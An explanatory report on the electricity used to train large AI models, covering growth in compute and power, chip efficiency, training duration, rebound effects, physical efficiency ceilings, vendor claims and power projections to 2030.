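EPRI finds that the compute of the ten largest models has grown 4.2x a year since 2018. Pilz and colleagues found growth of 2.0x a year in the power of leading AI supercomputers and 1.34x in their efficiency. The rest of the growth in compute is therefore

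4.2 ÷ (2.0 × 1.34) ≈ 1.57x a year

Longer training runs account for most of the remainder. Epoch AI examined 38 language models released after 2020, each among the five largest of its time, and found that training time grew 1.4x a year (90 per cent confidence interval 1.3 to 1.5), which explains about three quarters of the remainder on a logarithmic scale. In a separate analysis of the ten largest models since 2018, Epoch AI found growth of 1.53x a year, enough to explain nearly all of it.

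The evidence on utilisation is weaker. The second analysis had utilisation figures for only 22 models and found growth of 1.1x a year, with an interval of 1.0 to 1.2. EPRI describes the upward trend as not statistically significant and leaves it out of its model. If the 1.1x estimate is right, it would account for another fifth of the remainder.

That leaves about 1.02x a year for narrower number formats, well within the margin of error. Pilz and colleagues note that training moved from 32-bit to 16-bit arithmetic during their study period, and only partly to 8-bit. Their 16-bit efficiency trend does not include any gain from these changes. According to EPRI, most recent models up to mid-2025 still trained in 16 bits, though NVIDIA and the Chinese company DeepSeek had trained models at least partly in 8-bit floating point (FP8). A complete switch to 8-bit that doubled efficiency over five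 years would add 1.15x a year during that period and no further growth afterward.

The next table combines these rates, using 1.4x for duration and 1.1x for utilisation.

| Factor | Growth factor | Effect on power | Effect on energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | 4.2x a year | raises | raises |
| Hardware efficiency | 1.34x a year | lowers | lowers |
| Utilisation | 1.1x a year, uncertain | lowers | lowers |
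| Duration | 1.4x a year | lowers | none |
| Result | | 2.0x a year | 2.8x a year |

Spreading a training run over more days lowers its power but leaves its energy unchanged. The power of the largest runs is commonly found to double every year, but their energy has doubled about every eight months because runs have also become longer. GPT-3 trained for two weeks, according to Epoch AI, while Grok 4's estimated chip-hours would have taken 51 days on all 200,000 chips in Colossus, or 102 days on half of them. Poleg's *Frontier training power draw* plots Epoch AI's estimates and finds that record power has risen only about twentyfold since GPT-3, compared with a 240-fold rise in energy.

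The exact shares depend on the trends used. EPRI divides compute growth of 4x a year by a 1.4x gain in efficiency and a 1.26x increase in training duration to get power growth of 2.27x a year. The 1.26x is for notable models since 2010, but EPRI gives about 1.5x for the ten largest since 2018, which would lower power growth to 1.9x. If compute grows 5x a year and power 2.2x, the remainder rises to 1.7x, slightly more than longer runs and better utilisation can explain. Nearly all these rates come from Epoch AI's databases, so their agreement is not independent confirmation.

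Training runs cannot keep getting longer at this rate. Chips and training methods improve during a run, so a developer who starts later can finish at the same time with a better model. Epoch AI estimates that runs longer than about nine months are not worthwhile and that the largest models will reach this limit around 2027. After that, developers must add power faster or accept slower growth in compute.

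### The same run on newer hardware

More efficient hardware considerably reduces the energy needed to train a model with a fixed number of operations. The table shows the estimated energy needed to perform Llama 3.1 405B's 3.8 × 10²⁵ training operations on each of four NVIDIA chip models, based on their data-sheet efficiencies and the original run's utilisation and overheads.

| Chip | Year | Format | Facility energy |
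|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 2020 | BF16 | 61 GWh |
| H100 | 2022 | BF16 | 34 GWh |
| B200 | 2024 | BF16 | 21 GWh |
| B200 | 2024 | FP8 | 11 GWh |
| B300 | 2025 | BF16 | 27 GWh |
| B300 | 2025 | FP8 | 13 GWh |

Moving from the A100 to the B200 cuts training energy by 65 per cent in BF16, and by 83 per cent if training also switches to FP8. The FP8 figure is optimistic because, according to EPRI, training in 8 bits may lower utilisation or produce a worse model. The GB200's lower server overhead could bring energy use another 16 per cent below the B200's. Over the same years, the energy used by the largest training run rose from about 1 GWh to several hundred GWh.

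The energy needed to reach a given level of capability has fallen even faster because training methods have also improved. EPRI cites an estimate that these improvements cut the compute needed for a given result about threefold each year. Together with hardware gains of 1.34x a year, they would cut the energy by a factor of four annually. EPRI reports that DeepSeek-V3 matched or beat Llama 3.1 405B on benchmarks with about a tenth of the training compute and a power draw of around 3 megawatts. At the efficiency of Meta's Llama run, that much compute would take 3 or 4 GWh.

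### Whether efficiency saves energy

Developers have mostly used these gains to train larger models rather than to train equally capable models with less electricity. Economists call the extra consumption that follows an efficiency gain a rebound. If the rebound exceeds the original saving, total energy use rises. This is called the Jevons paradox, after William Stanley Jevons, who described it for coal in 1865. It is disputed whether efficiency gains have caused the growth in AI's energy use or have only been too small to prevent it.

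If hardware efficiency rises by a factor of g and developers respond by increasing their compute by a factor of gᵉ, energy use changes by a factor of gᵉ⁻¹. It falls if e is below 1, stays the same if e equals 1 and rises if e is above 1. For efficiency to explain all the growth in training compute, e would have to be about 4.9, since 1.34 to the power 4.9 is 4.2. That would be an extraordinarily strong response, so something else must explain much of the growth.

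Savings on electricity alone would produce only a small rebound in energy use. Epoch AI puts the cost of training Grok 4 at $490 million and assumes an electricity price of 8 to 20 cents per kilowatt-hour. At those prices, the 310 GWh used for training cost $25 million to $62 million, or 5 to 13 per cent of the total. Doubling efficiency would halve this expense. A developer with a fixed budget could then buy 3 to 7 per cent more compute, but energy use would still fall by almost half.

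A developer whose site can draw only 300 megawatts would use chips that are twice as efficient to do twice as much computing, saving no energy. EPRI similarly warns that a breakthrough in efficiency could speed up the growth of compute instead of slowing the growth of power use, particularly if power is the main constraint. It adds that companies' plans for much larger sites are some evidence against such a constraint in the short term. Ostrovsky reports that grid connections have delayed new data centres, but that owners have got around this by installing gas turbines.

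Chips that perform more operations per watt also tend to perform more per dollar. EPRI estimates that AI chips deliver about 40 per cent more operations per watt each year and 30 per cent more per dollar, so a dollar's worth of chips draws about as much power as before. Power demand then grows roughly in line with spending. According to figures EPRI cites, the cost of training leading models grows 2.4x a year, slightly faster than the power used to train them. On this view, the size of the rebound depends on whether better chips lead companies to invest more.

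After DeepSeek achieved a large gain in efficiency with the low-cost reasoning model it released in January 2025, every large American cloud company announced substantial increases in AI spending for the year, according to EPRI. Computing capacity also grew as running models became more efficient. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that the industry's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year while its computing capacity grew 2.6-fold, so companies got almost 1.8 times as much agent work from each unit of compute. Neither case shows what companies would have bought without the efficiency gains.

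Koomey and Masanet, in *Understanding AI Energy Use*, reject the Jevons explanation and argue that demand for AI is growing faster than efficiency because the technology is new and spreading quickly. They acknowledge that AI researchers have often used efficiency gains to train bigger models, which increased electricity use. Their main counterexample is data centres in general, whose electricity use roughly doubled between 2000 and 2005. Operators then concentrated on efficiency. Growth was slower from 2005 to 2010, and consumption changed little from 2010 to 2018 even though demand for computing rose.

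That example shows that efficiency can hold down total consumption for years, but it may be a poor guide to the present. Our World in Data, using estimates by the International Energy Agency (IEA), puts data centres' electricity use at about 270 terawatt-hours (TWh; one is 1,000 GWh) in 2020 and 485 in 2025, growth of 12 per cent a year. Efficiency gains have not stopped energy use from rising, but nobody has shown that they caused most of the rise.

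Koomey and Masanet say that many recent assessments of AI's effects lack rigour, and they urge caution about all projections of data-centre electricity use, including modest ones. They want researchers to measure energy and economic effects before and after companies deploy new AI systems. Mytton found similar weaknesses in 258 estimates of data-centre energy from 46 publications between 2007 and 2021, and considered only two of the sources reliable.

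### What a final-run figure leaves out

The 310 GWh figure for Grok 4 covers only the run that produced the finished model. Before such a run, developers train small models to test ideas and compare designs, and they abandon attempts that go wrong. Ostrovsky reports that the final run accounted for less than a quarter of spending on research and development compute at OpenAI and two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai. If the same was true at xAI, developing Grok 4 would have taken more than 1,200 GWh. This is only an illustration, since xAI was not among the three companies and the energy used per dollar of compute can vary between experiments.

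Reinforcement learning, in which a model practises on tasks and software rewards good answers, adds to the uncertainty because operation counts based on parameters and training text leave it out. Developers use it heavily for reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Reinforcement learning probably also delivers fewer operations per joule than ordinary training, because the model has to generate long answers, which Chung and colleagues found inefficient.

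After training, a company uses further energy each time someone runs the model. Estimates of how companies divide their resources vary widely:

| Company or group | Training | Experiments | Running models |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, planned spending for 2024 | 50% | 17% | 33% |
| Google, energy, about 2019 to 2021 | 40% | not separate | 60% |
| Facebook, power capacity, 2022 or earlier | 20% | 10% | 70% |
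| AI industry, power, 2025 | about a third | about a third | about a third |

The first three rows come from reports that EPRI cites, and the last row comes from Epoch AI. The Google and Facebook figures predate the chatbot boom. The OpenAI figures are in dollars rather than units of energy.

Our World in Data thinks that running models probably uses most of the energy, noting that Grok 4's training used about 0.2 per cent of the 155 TWh that AI-focused data centres consumed in 2025. One run is weak evidence about training as a whole, but the total makes an equal three-way split hard to believe. Two thirds of 155 TWh would be enough for more than 80 development programmes of 1,200 GWh each, and few companies work on that scale. The split may hold for the leading AI developers but not for AI data centres as a whole.

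Recent disclosures give more detail about using models than about training them. In 2025, Google estimated that the median text prompt to Gemini used 0.24 watt-hours, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said an average ChatGPT query used 0.34 watt-hours, without explaining the calculation. At Google's figure, the 310 GWh used to train Grok 4 would power 1.3 trillion prompts, or three and a half years of use at a billion prompts a day. Agents that reason through a task need far more energy, about 50 watt-hours of GPU electricity per request by the IEA's estimate. A billion such requests a day would use as much energy as Grok 4's training in about six days.

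## Physical limits and projections

Physics limits how many operations a conventional chip can perform per joule. Ho and colleagues estimate that the limit for 16-bit arithmetic is about 200 times the H100's rated efficiency, with an uncertainty of a factor of five in either direction. Gains could slow well before chips reach that limit. Projections of AI's power needs in 2030 depend on how fast efficiency improves by then.

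### Landauer's limit

The physicist Rolf Landauer argued in 1961 that erasing a bit must release a minimum amount of heat. Before the erasure the bit could be 0 or 1, and afterwards it has one known value, so its entropy falls by k ln 2, where k is Boltzmann's constant. Total entropy cannot fall, so the surroundings at temperature T must absorb at least this much heat:

E = kT ln 2

At 300 kelvin (27 °C), Landauer's limit, the minimum energy needed to erase one bit, is E = 1.38 × 10⁻²³ × 300 × 0.693 ≈ 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules. At its rated power, the H100 uses 0.71 picojoules for a 16-bit operation, enough to erase about 250 million bits at this limit.

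A transistor needs more energy than Landauer's limit of kT ln 2 to hold a bit reliably. The chance that random thermal motion carries an electron over an energy barrier of height E is roughly e^(−E/kT). With a barrier of kT ln 2, the chance is one half, which makes the bit useless. If a tenth of the H100's 80 billion transistors switch in each clock cycle, the chip makes about 1.5 × 10¹⁹ switches a second. Keeping errors to about one a second would take a barrier of 44 kT, or 1.8 × 10⁻¹⁹ joules, which is more than 60 times Landauer's limit.

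Today's logic gates use between 10⁻¹⁶ and 10⁻¹³ joules per switch because they run at voltages high enough to switch quickly and have to charge the wires attached to them.

### A ceiling for conventional chips

Nearly all digital processors use complementary metal-oxide-semiconductor (CMOS) transistors. To estimate the most that such chips could achieve, Ho and colleagues add up two costs of a 4-bit operation, switching transistors and charging wires:

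energy per operation = Q × N + C × L × M × V²

Q is the energy of one switch and N is the number of transistors that switch. C is the capacitance of a metre of wire, L is the average length of a wire, M is the number of wires that the operation charges, and V is the supply voltage. The table gives each quantity's range and geometric midpoint.

| Quantity | Range | Midpoint |
|---|---|---|
| Energy per switch (Q) | 3 × 10⁻²⁰ to 10⁻¹⁸ J | 1.7 × 10⁻¹⁹ J |
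| Transistors switched (N) | 30 to 3,000 | 300 |
| Wire capacitance (C) | 20 to 200 pF per metre | 63 pF per metre |
| Wire length (L) | 12.5 to 190 nm | 49 nm |
| Wires charged (M) | 30 to 3,000 | 300 |
| Supply voltage (V) | 0.1 to 0.6 V | 0.24 V |

The lowest estimate of the number of transistors assumes a bare 4-bit multiplier, which needs about 300, of which perhaps a tenth switch in any cycle. The highest assumes ten times as much circuitry, with every transistor switching. Ho and colleagues base their estimate of wire length on the H100. If all its power went into charging wires, each switching transistor would charge about 240 nanometres of wire, five times the spacing between gates in a leading manufacturing process. They assume this ratio holds as gates move closer together.

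The model ignores leakage, a possible third source of energy use, because fin-shaped transistors leak so little current. A chip with 80 billion of them would waste about 0.01 watts through leakage, compared with 520 watts for the same number of the older, flat transistors they replaced.

At the midpoints, the two costs are almost equal:

switching: 1.7 × 10⁻¹⁹ × 300 ≈ 5.2 × 10⁻¹⁷ J

wires: 6.32 × 10⁻¹¹ × 4.87 × 10⁻⁸ × 300 × 0.06 ≈ 5.5 × 10⁻¹⁷ J

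The sum of the two midpoint energies corresponds to about 9,300 trillion operations per joule. Ho and colleagues instead drew random values from the ranges, uniformly on a logarithmic scale, and repeated the calculation many times. The geometric mean of their results is lower, at 4,700 trillion, because in many draws one of the two energies is far above its midpoint and makes up most of the sum. The standard deviation is 0.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of five, so about two thirds of the results lie between 940 and 24,000 trillion.

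The comparison with the H100 requires converting from 4-bit to 16-bit operations. Ho and colleagues assume that energy grows with the square of the width, so they divide by 16:

4,700 trillion ÷ 16 ≈ 290 trillion 16-bit operations per joule

290 trillion ÷ 1.4 trillion ≈ 207

This conversion is debatable, because halving the width of a complete arithmetic unit only about doubles its operations per joule. By that rule, the divisor would be 4 and the ceiling about 830 times the H100's efficiency. Comparing FP4 with FP4 avoids the conversion and puts the ceiling at about 440 times the B300's rated 10.7 trillion operations per joule.

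### What could raise or lower the ceiling

The estimate applies only to digital chips that compute with electric charge, keep memory separate from logic and turn the energy of each switching operation into heat. Technologies that differ in any of these ways could surpass the estimated limit.

Reversible computing is the most fundamental alternative. Landauer's limit applies to erasing information, so a computer that never erased any could in principle use less energy. Such a machine would also have to charge its wires gradually. Charging a wire abruptly and then discharging it wastes CV², but raising the voltage steadily over a time t wastes only about

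(RC ÷ t) × CV²

where R is the wire's resistance and t is much longer than RC. Taking ten times as long cuts the loss tenfold, so the saving comes at the price of speed. At 2023 prices, running an H100 at full rated power for five years cost about $3,000, a tenth of the price of the chip. With that ratio, a buyer who needed twice as many chips to do the same work would lose money even if they used no electricity at all. Ho and colleagues add that reversible chips would need a substantially different design, because signals have to arrive at precisely coordinated times.

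The paper also excludes several other technologies that could each raise the efficiency limit, and it does not estimate by how much. Optical links would carry data without charging long wires, and computing inside the memory would avoid moving much of the data. Carbon nanotube wires and transistors made with ferroelectric materials might reduce the energy used each time a transistor switches. Analogue circuits can add and multiply using currents and voltages directly, though with limited precision.

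The efficiency ceiling could be lower if chips cannot run at very low voltages. In theory a transistor can switch at 0.036 volts, but circuits slow down at low voltage and leak for longer during each operation. One study that Ho and colleagues cite found that energy use was lowest at around 0.2 volts. Another argued that practical chips need at least 0.5 volts, of which 0.2 keeps leakage low and 0.3 delivers enough current. Restricting the voltage to between 0.5 and 0.6 volts makes the midpoint energy estimate about three times as high, which would lower the ceiling from 207 to about 70 times the H100's efficiency.

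Data movement is a more serious problem, because the model includes only the short wires inside an arithmetic unit. At the ceiling, a 4-bit operation takes about 0.0002 pJ. Reading a 4-bit number from external memory takes about 20 pJ at today's 5 pJ per bit, as much energy as 94,000 such operations. Multiplying two 8,192 × 8,192 matrices takes only 8,192 operations per input number, so even if the chip read each number just once, reading would use more than ten times as much energy as the arithmetic. Unless memory and links between chips also became far more efficient, the ceiling for whole machines would be far below the one for arithmetic.

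### When the gains might run out

If efficiency grows by a factor of g each year, an F-fold gain takes ln F ÷ ln g years. The table counts from the H100's release in September 2022 and includes ceilings one standard deviation below and above the central estimate.

| Ceiling relative to the H100 | At 1.4x a year | At 1.2x a year |
|---|---|---|
| 41-fold | 11 years (2033) | 20 years (2043) |
| 207-fold | 16 years (2038) | 29 years (2051) |
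| 1,040-fold | 21 years (2043) | 38 years (2060) |

The date when efficiency reaches the ceiling depends about as much on the growth rate as on the ceiling. For 16-bit arithmetic, chip specifications since 2020 support efficiency growth of 1.2x to 1.3x a year, so the later dates fit the evidence better. Using the same estimate, EPRI similarly expects no binding limit for at least a decade, but it notes that progress could slow before then, as it did when Koomey's law weakened after 2000.

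These dates assume that growth continues at full speed until it stops, which is unlikely. An industry roadmap from 2022, which Ho and colleagues use for several of their ranges, expects little improvement in transistors and wires. It projects that gate spacing will shrink from 48 to 38 nanometres by 2037, that supply voltage will fall from about 0.7 to 0.6 volts and that wire capacitance will not fall at all. Together these changes would reduce the energy of charging a wire by

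(48 ÷ 38) × (0.7 ÷ 0.6)² ≈ 1.7-fold

Over the same 15 years, growth of 1.2x a year would multiply efficiency by 15, and growth of 1.4x a year would multiply it by 156. Nearly all of either gain would have to come from charging fewer wires per operation, through better circuit design, packaging and number formats. Designers have made such reductions before, as in the H100, but each one leaves less overhead to remove.

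At 4.2x a year, growth in training compute would offset even the full 207-fold efficiency gain in less than four years. At the median ceiling, repeating Grok 4's training would take about 2 GWh, not much more than GPT-3 took in 2020, but a run 207 times as large would take as much energy as Grok 4 did.

### The end of gains from narrower formats

Narrower number formats account for about two thirds, on a logarithmic scale, of the improvement in rated efficiency from the A100 to the B300, and this source of improvement will run out first. Going from 16 bits to 4 halved the width twice. The width can be halved only twice more, to a single bit, and if each halving doubles efficiency, the remaining gain is at most fourfold.

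In practice, moving from 4-bit to 2-bit formats would improve efficiency less than the bit widths suggest. NVIDIA's NVFP4 groups numbers in blocks of 16 that share an 8-bit scale factor, so each number takes 4.5 bits. A 2-bit format with the same scale factors would take 2.5 bits per number and reduce memory traffic by a factor of 1.8 instead of 2. The multiplier is also already a minor part of the arithmetic unit, and the circuits that add up the products have to stay wide because a sum of thousands of small numbers needs many more bits than any one of them.

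Developers have to show that models still learn well in low-precision formats. DeepSeek-V3 was trained successfully at large scale using FP8 for part of the arithmetic.

FP4 training is plausible for the largest models but not yet well established. In 2025, NVIDIA reported that it had trained a 12-billion-parameter model on 10 trillion tokens in NVFP4 and achieved accuracy close to that of an FP8 version. It kept some layers in higher precision, so the run did not get the full benefit of FP4. The model was also far smaller than Llama 3.1 405B. NVIDIA has a commercial interest in the result because it sells chips that support FP4.

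Once developers have moved to FP4, efficiency can grow only as fast as the hardware improves at a fixed bit width. Based on NVIDIA's chips since the A100, efficiency growth would fall from 1.65x a year to between 1.2x and 1.3x.

### Vendors' targets

Chip makers advertise much faster efficiency gains than chip specifications show for a fixed number format. Their claims may be accurate for the comparisons they make, but the companies choose the baseline, the workload and the number format.

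| Claim | Baseline | What it measures | Growth factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| AMD: 30x by 2025 | AMD servers of 2020 | performance per watt of a server, for AI training and scientific computing | 1.97x a year |
| AMD: 20x by 2030 | a rack of 2024 | performance per watt of a rack, for training and running AI models | 1.65x a year |
| NVIDIA: 25x | H100 | energy for particular tasks in running models, on Blackwell | one generation |

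AMD announced in 2025 that it had exceeded its first target and reached a 38x efficiency gain, with a server of four MI355X accelerators and one CPU. Its measure combines FP64 arithmetic for science with narrower formats for AI, weighted by the expected energy use of each kind of server. The result therefore includes gains from changing number formats. It also compares AMD's new hardware with its own earlier products rather than with the most efficient hardware of 2020, so it overstates how far the industry advanced.

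AMD's 2030 target covers whole racks and accounts for memory and network speed as well as arithmetic, which makes it a better guide to delivered performance. But AMD assumes that developers will keep moving to lower precision. The required growth of 1.65x a year equals the rate at which NVIDIA's flagship chips improved in their narrowest format between 2020 and 2025. If FP4 is the narrowest useful format for training, AMD will need larger gains from memory, packaging and networks to meet the target.

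NVIDIA's claimed 25x gain is the hardest to generalise. EPRI contrasts it with a 62 per cent gain in peak performance per watt from the H100 to the B200, which it considers the right comparison for large training runs. Comparing the B200 at FP4 with the H100 at FP8 raises the rated gain to 3.2-fold. The remaining factor of about 8 must come from the workload, the software or how the chips are connected.

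A vendor can honestly obtain such a factor by choosing a very large model and a strict limit on response time, so that the older system can serve only a few requests at once. Chung and colleagues measured a median gain of 1.54-fold on language models, with a best case of about 5.6-fold. NVIDIA's figure may hold for some customers, but it is a poor basis for forecasting the energy use of AI as a whole.

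### Power projections to 2030

Pilz and colleagues project that the leading AI supercomputer will need about 9 gigawatts (GW) in June 2030, compared with 300 megawatts in March 2025. It would have 2 million chips and cost about $200 billion. They extrapolated past growth in power without forecasting efficiency separately. In their trends, power doubles every 13 months, or grows 1.9x a year, while performance grows 2.5x a year, which implies that efficiency grows about 1.32x a year.

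EPRI and Epoch AI forecast the power demand of the largest single training run. They divide growth in training compute of 4.2x a year by efficiency growth of 1.33x to 1.52x and by growth in training duration of 1.1x to 1.2x. The higher efficiency rate includes a one-time doubling from 8-bit training, spread over five years. This gives power growth of 2.2x to 2.9x a year, which Epoch AI estimates will require 4 to 16 GW by 2030.

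Both projections can be recalculated for other efficiency rates. For the leading supercomputer, the formula is

power in June 2030 = 300 MW × (2.5 ÷ g)^5.25

The calculation below takes the training run's power at the beginning of 2025 as 80 megawatts, based on EPRI's trend line, and multiplies it by 4.2 ÷ (1.15 × g) each year for five years.

| Efficiency growth (g) | Leading supercomputer | Largest training run |
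|---|---|---|
| 1.2x a year | 14 GW | 21 GW |
| 1.34x a year | 8 GW | 12 GW |
| 1.4x a year | 6 GW | 10 GW |

If efficiency grew by 1.2x a year instead of 1.4x, more than twice as much power would be needed in 2030. At the projected rates of growth, however, power demand would reach a given level only about a year earlier. A developer with a fixed limit on power would instead have less than half as much computing capacity.

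The assumption about training time matters even more. EPRI expects runs to lengthen by only 10 to 20 per cent a year because many already last about 100 days. With efficiency growing 1.34x a year, the largest run in 2030 would need about 4.5 GW rather than 12 GW if training times kept growing 1.4x a year. But it would last almost 18 months, well past the length at which runs stop being worthwhile.

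Updates from 2026 have not changed these projections much. Ostrovsky wrote in July that training a leading model could require 10 GW by the end of the decade if trends continue. The largest American power plant can generate only about 7 GW, so developers might have to link several sites. Epoch AI has outlined a 10 GW training run spread over a dozen sites, but expects developers to build single sites of several gigawatts first.

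Construction is slightly ahead of the trend that Pilz and colleagues found. Their trend gives about 0.9 GW for the largest site in November 2026, and New Carlisle already exceeds that, at about 1.2 GW with cooling and other overheads. They projected 2 GW for June 2028. The largest site that Epoch AI expects by 2028 is Microsoft's Fairwater in Wisconsin, with 2.26 GW of computing equipment, or roughly 2.7 GW in total. To reach 9 GW two years later, the largest site's power would have to grow 1.8x a year, and none of the sites on Epoch AI's list of the largest planned data centres approaches that size.

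Forecasts for the whole sector rise much more slowly. IEA's *Data centre electricity use surged in 2025* projects that electricity use will double across all data centres between 2025 and 2030 and triple in AI-focused ones, from 155 TWh to about 465 TWh, even though the energy needed per AI task is falling at an unprecedented rate. A 9 GW machine running all year would use 79 TWh, or 17 per cent of the 2030 total for AI-focused data centres, whereas Colossus at 300 MW would have used less than 2 per cent of the 2025 total. Both projections can be right only if AI computing becomes far more concentrated in its largest sites. Otherwise, the leading machine will be smaller than 9 GW or the sector will use more electricity than the IEA expects.

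EPRI's *Powering Intelligence 2026 FAQs* (2026) projects that data centres will use 9–17 per cent of US electricity in 2030, up from 4–5 per cent. Its scenarios differ in how many planned data centres companies finish. In the lowest scenario, companies complete most of the projects under construction and a quarter of those in advanced planning. In the middle scenario, which projects 13 per cent, they complete all the projects under construction, three quarters of those in advanced planning and a tenth of those in early planning.
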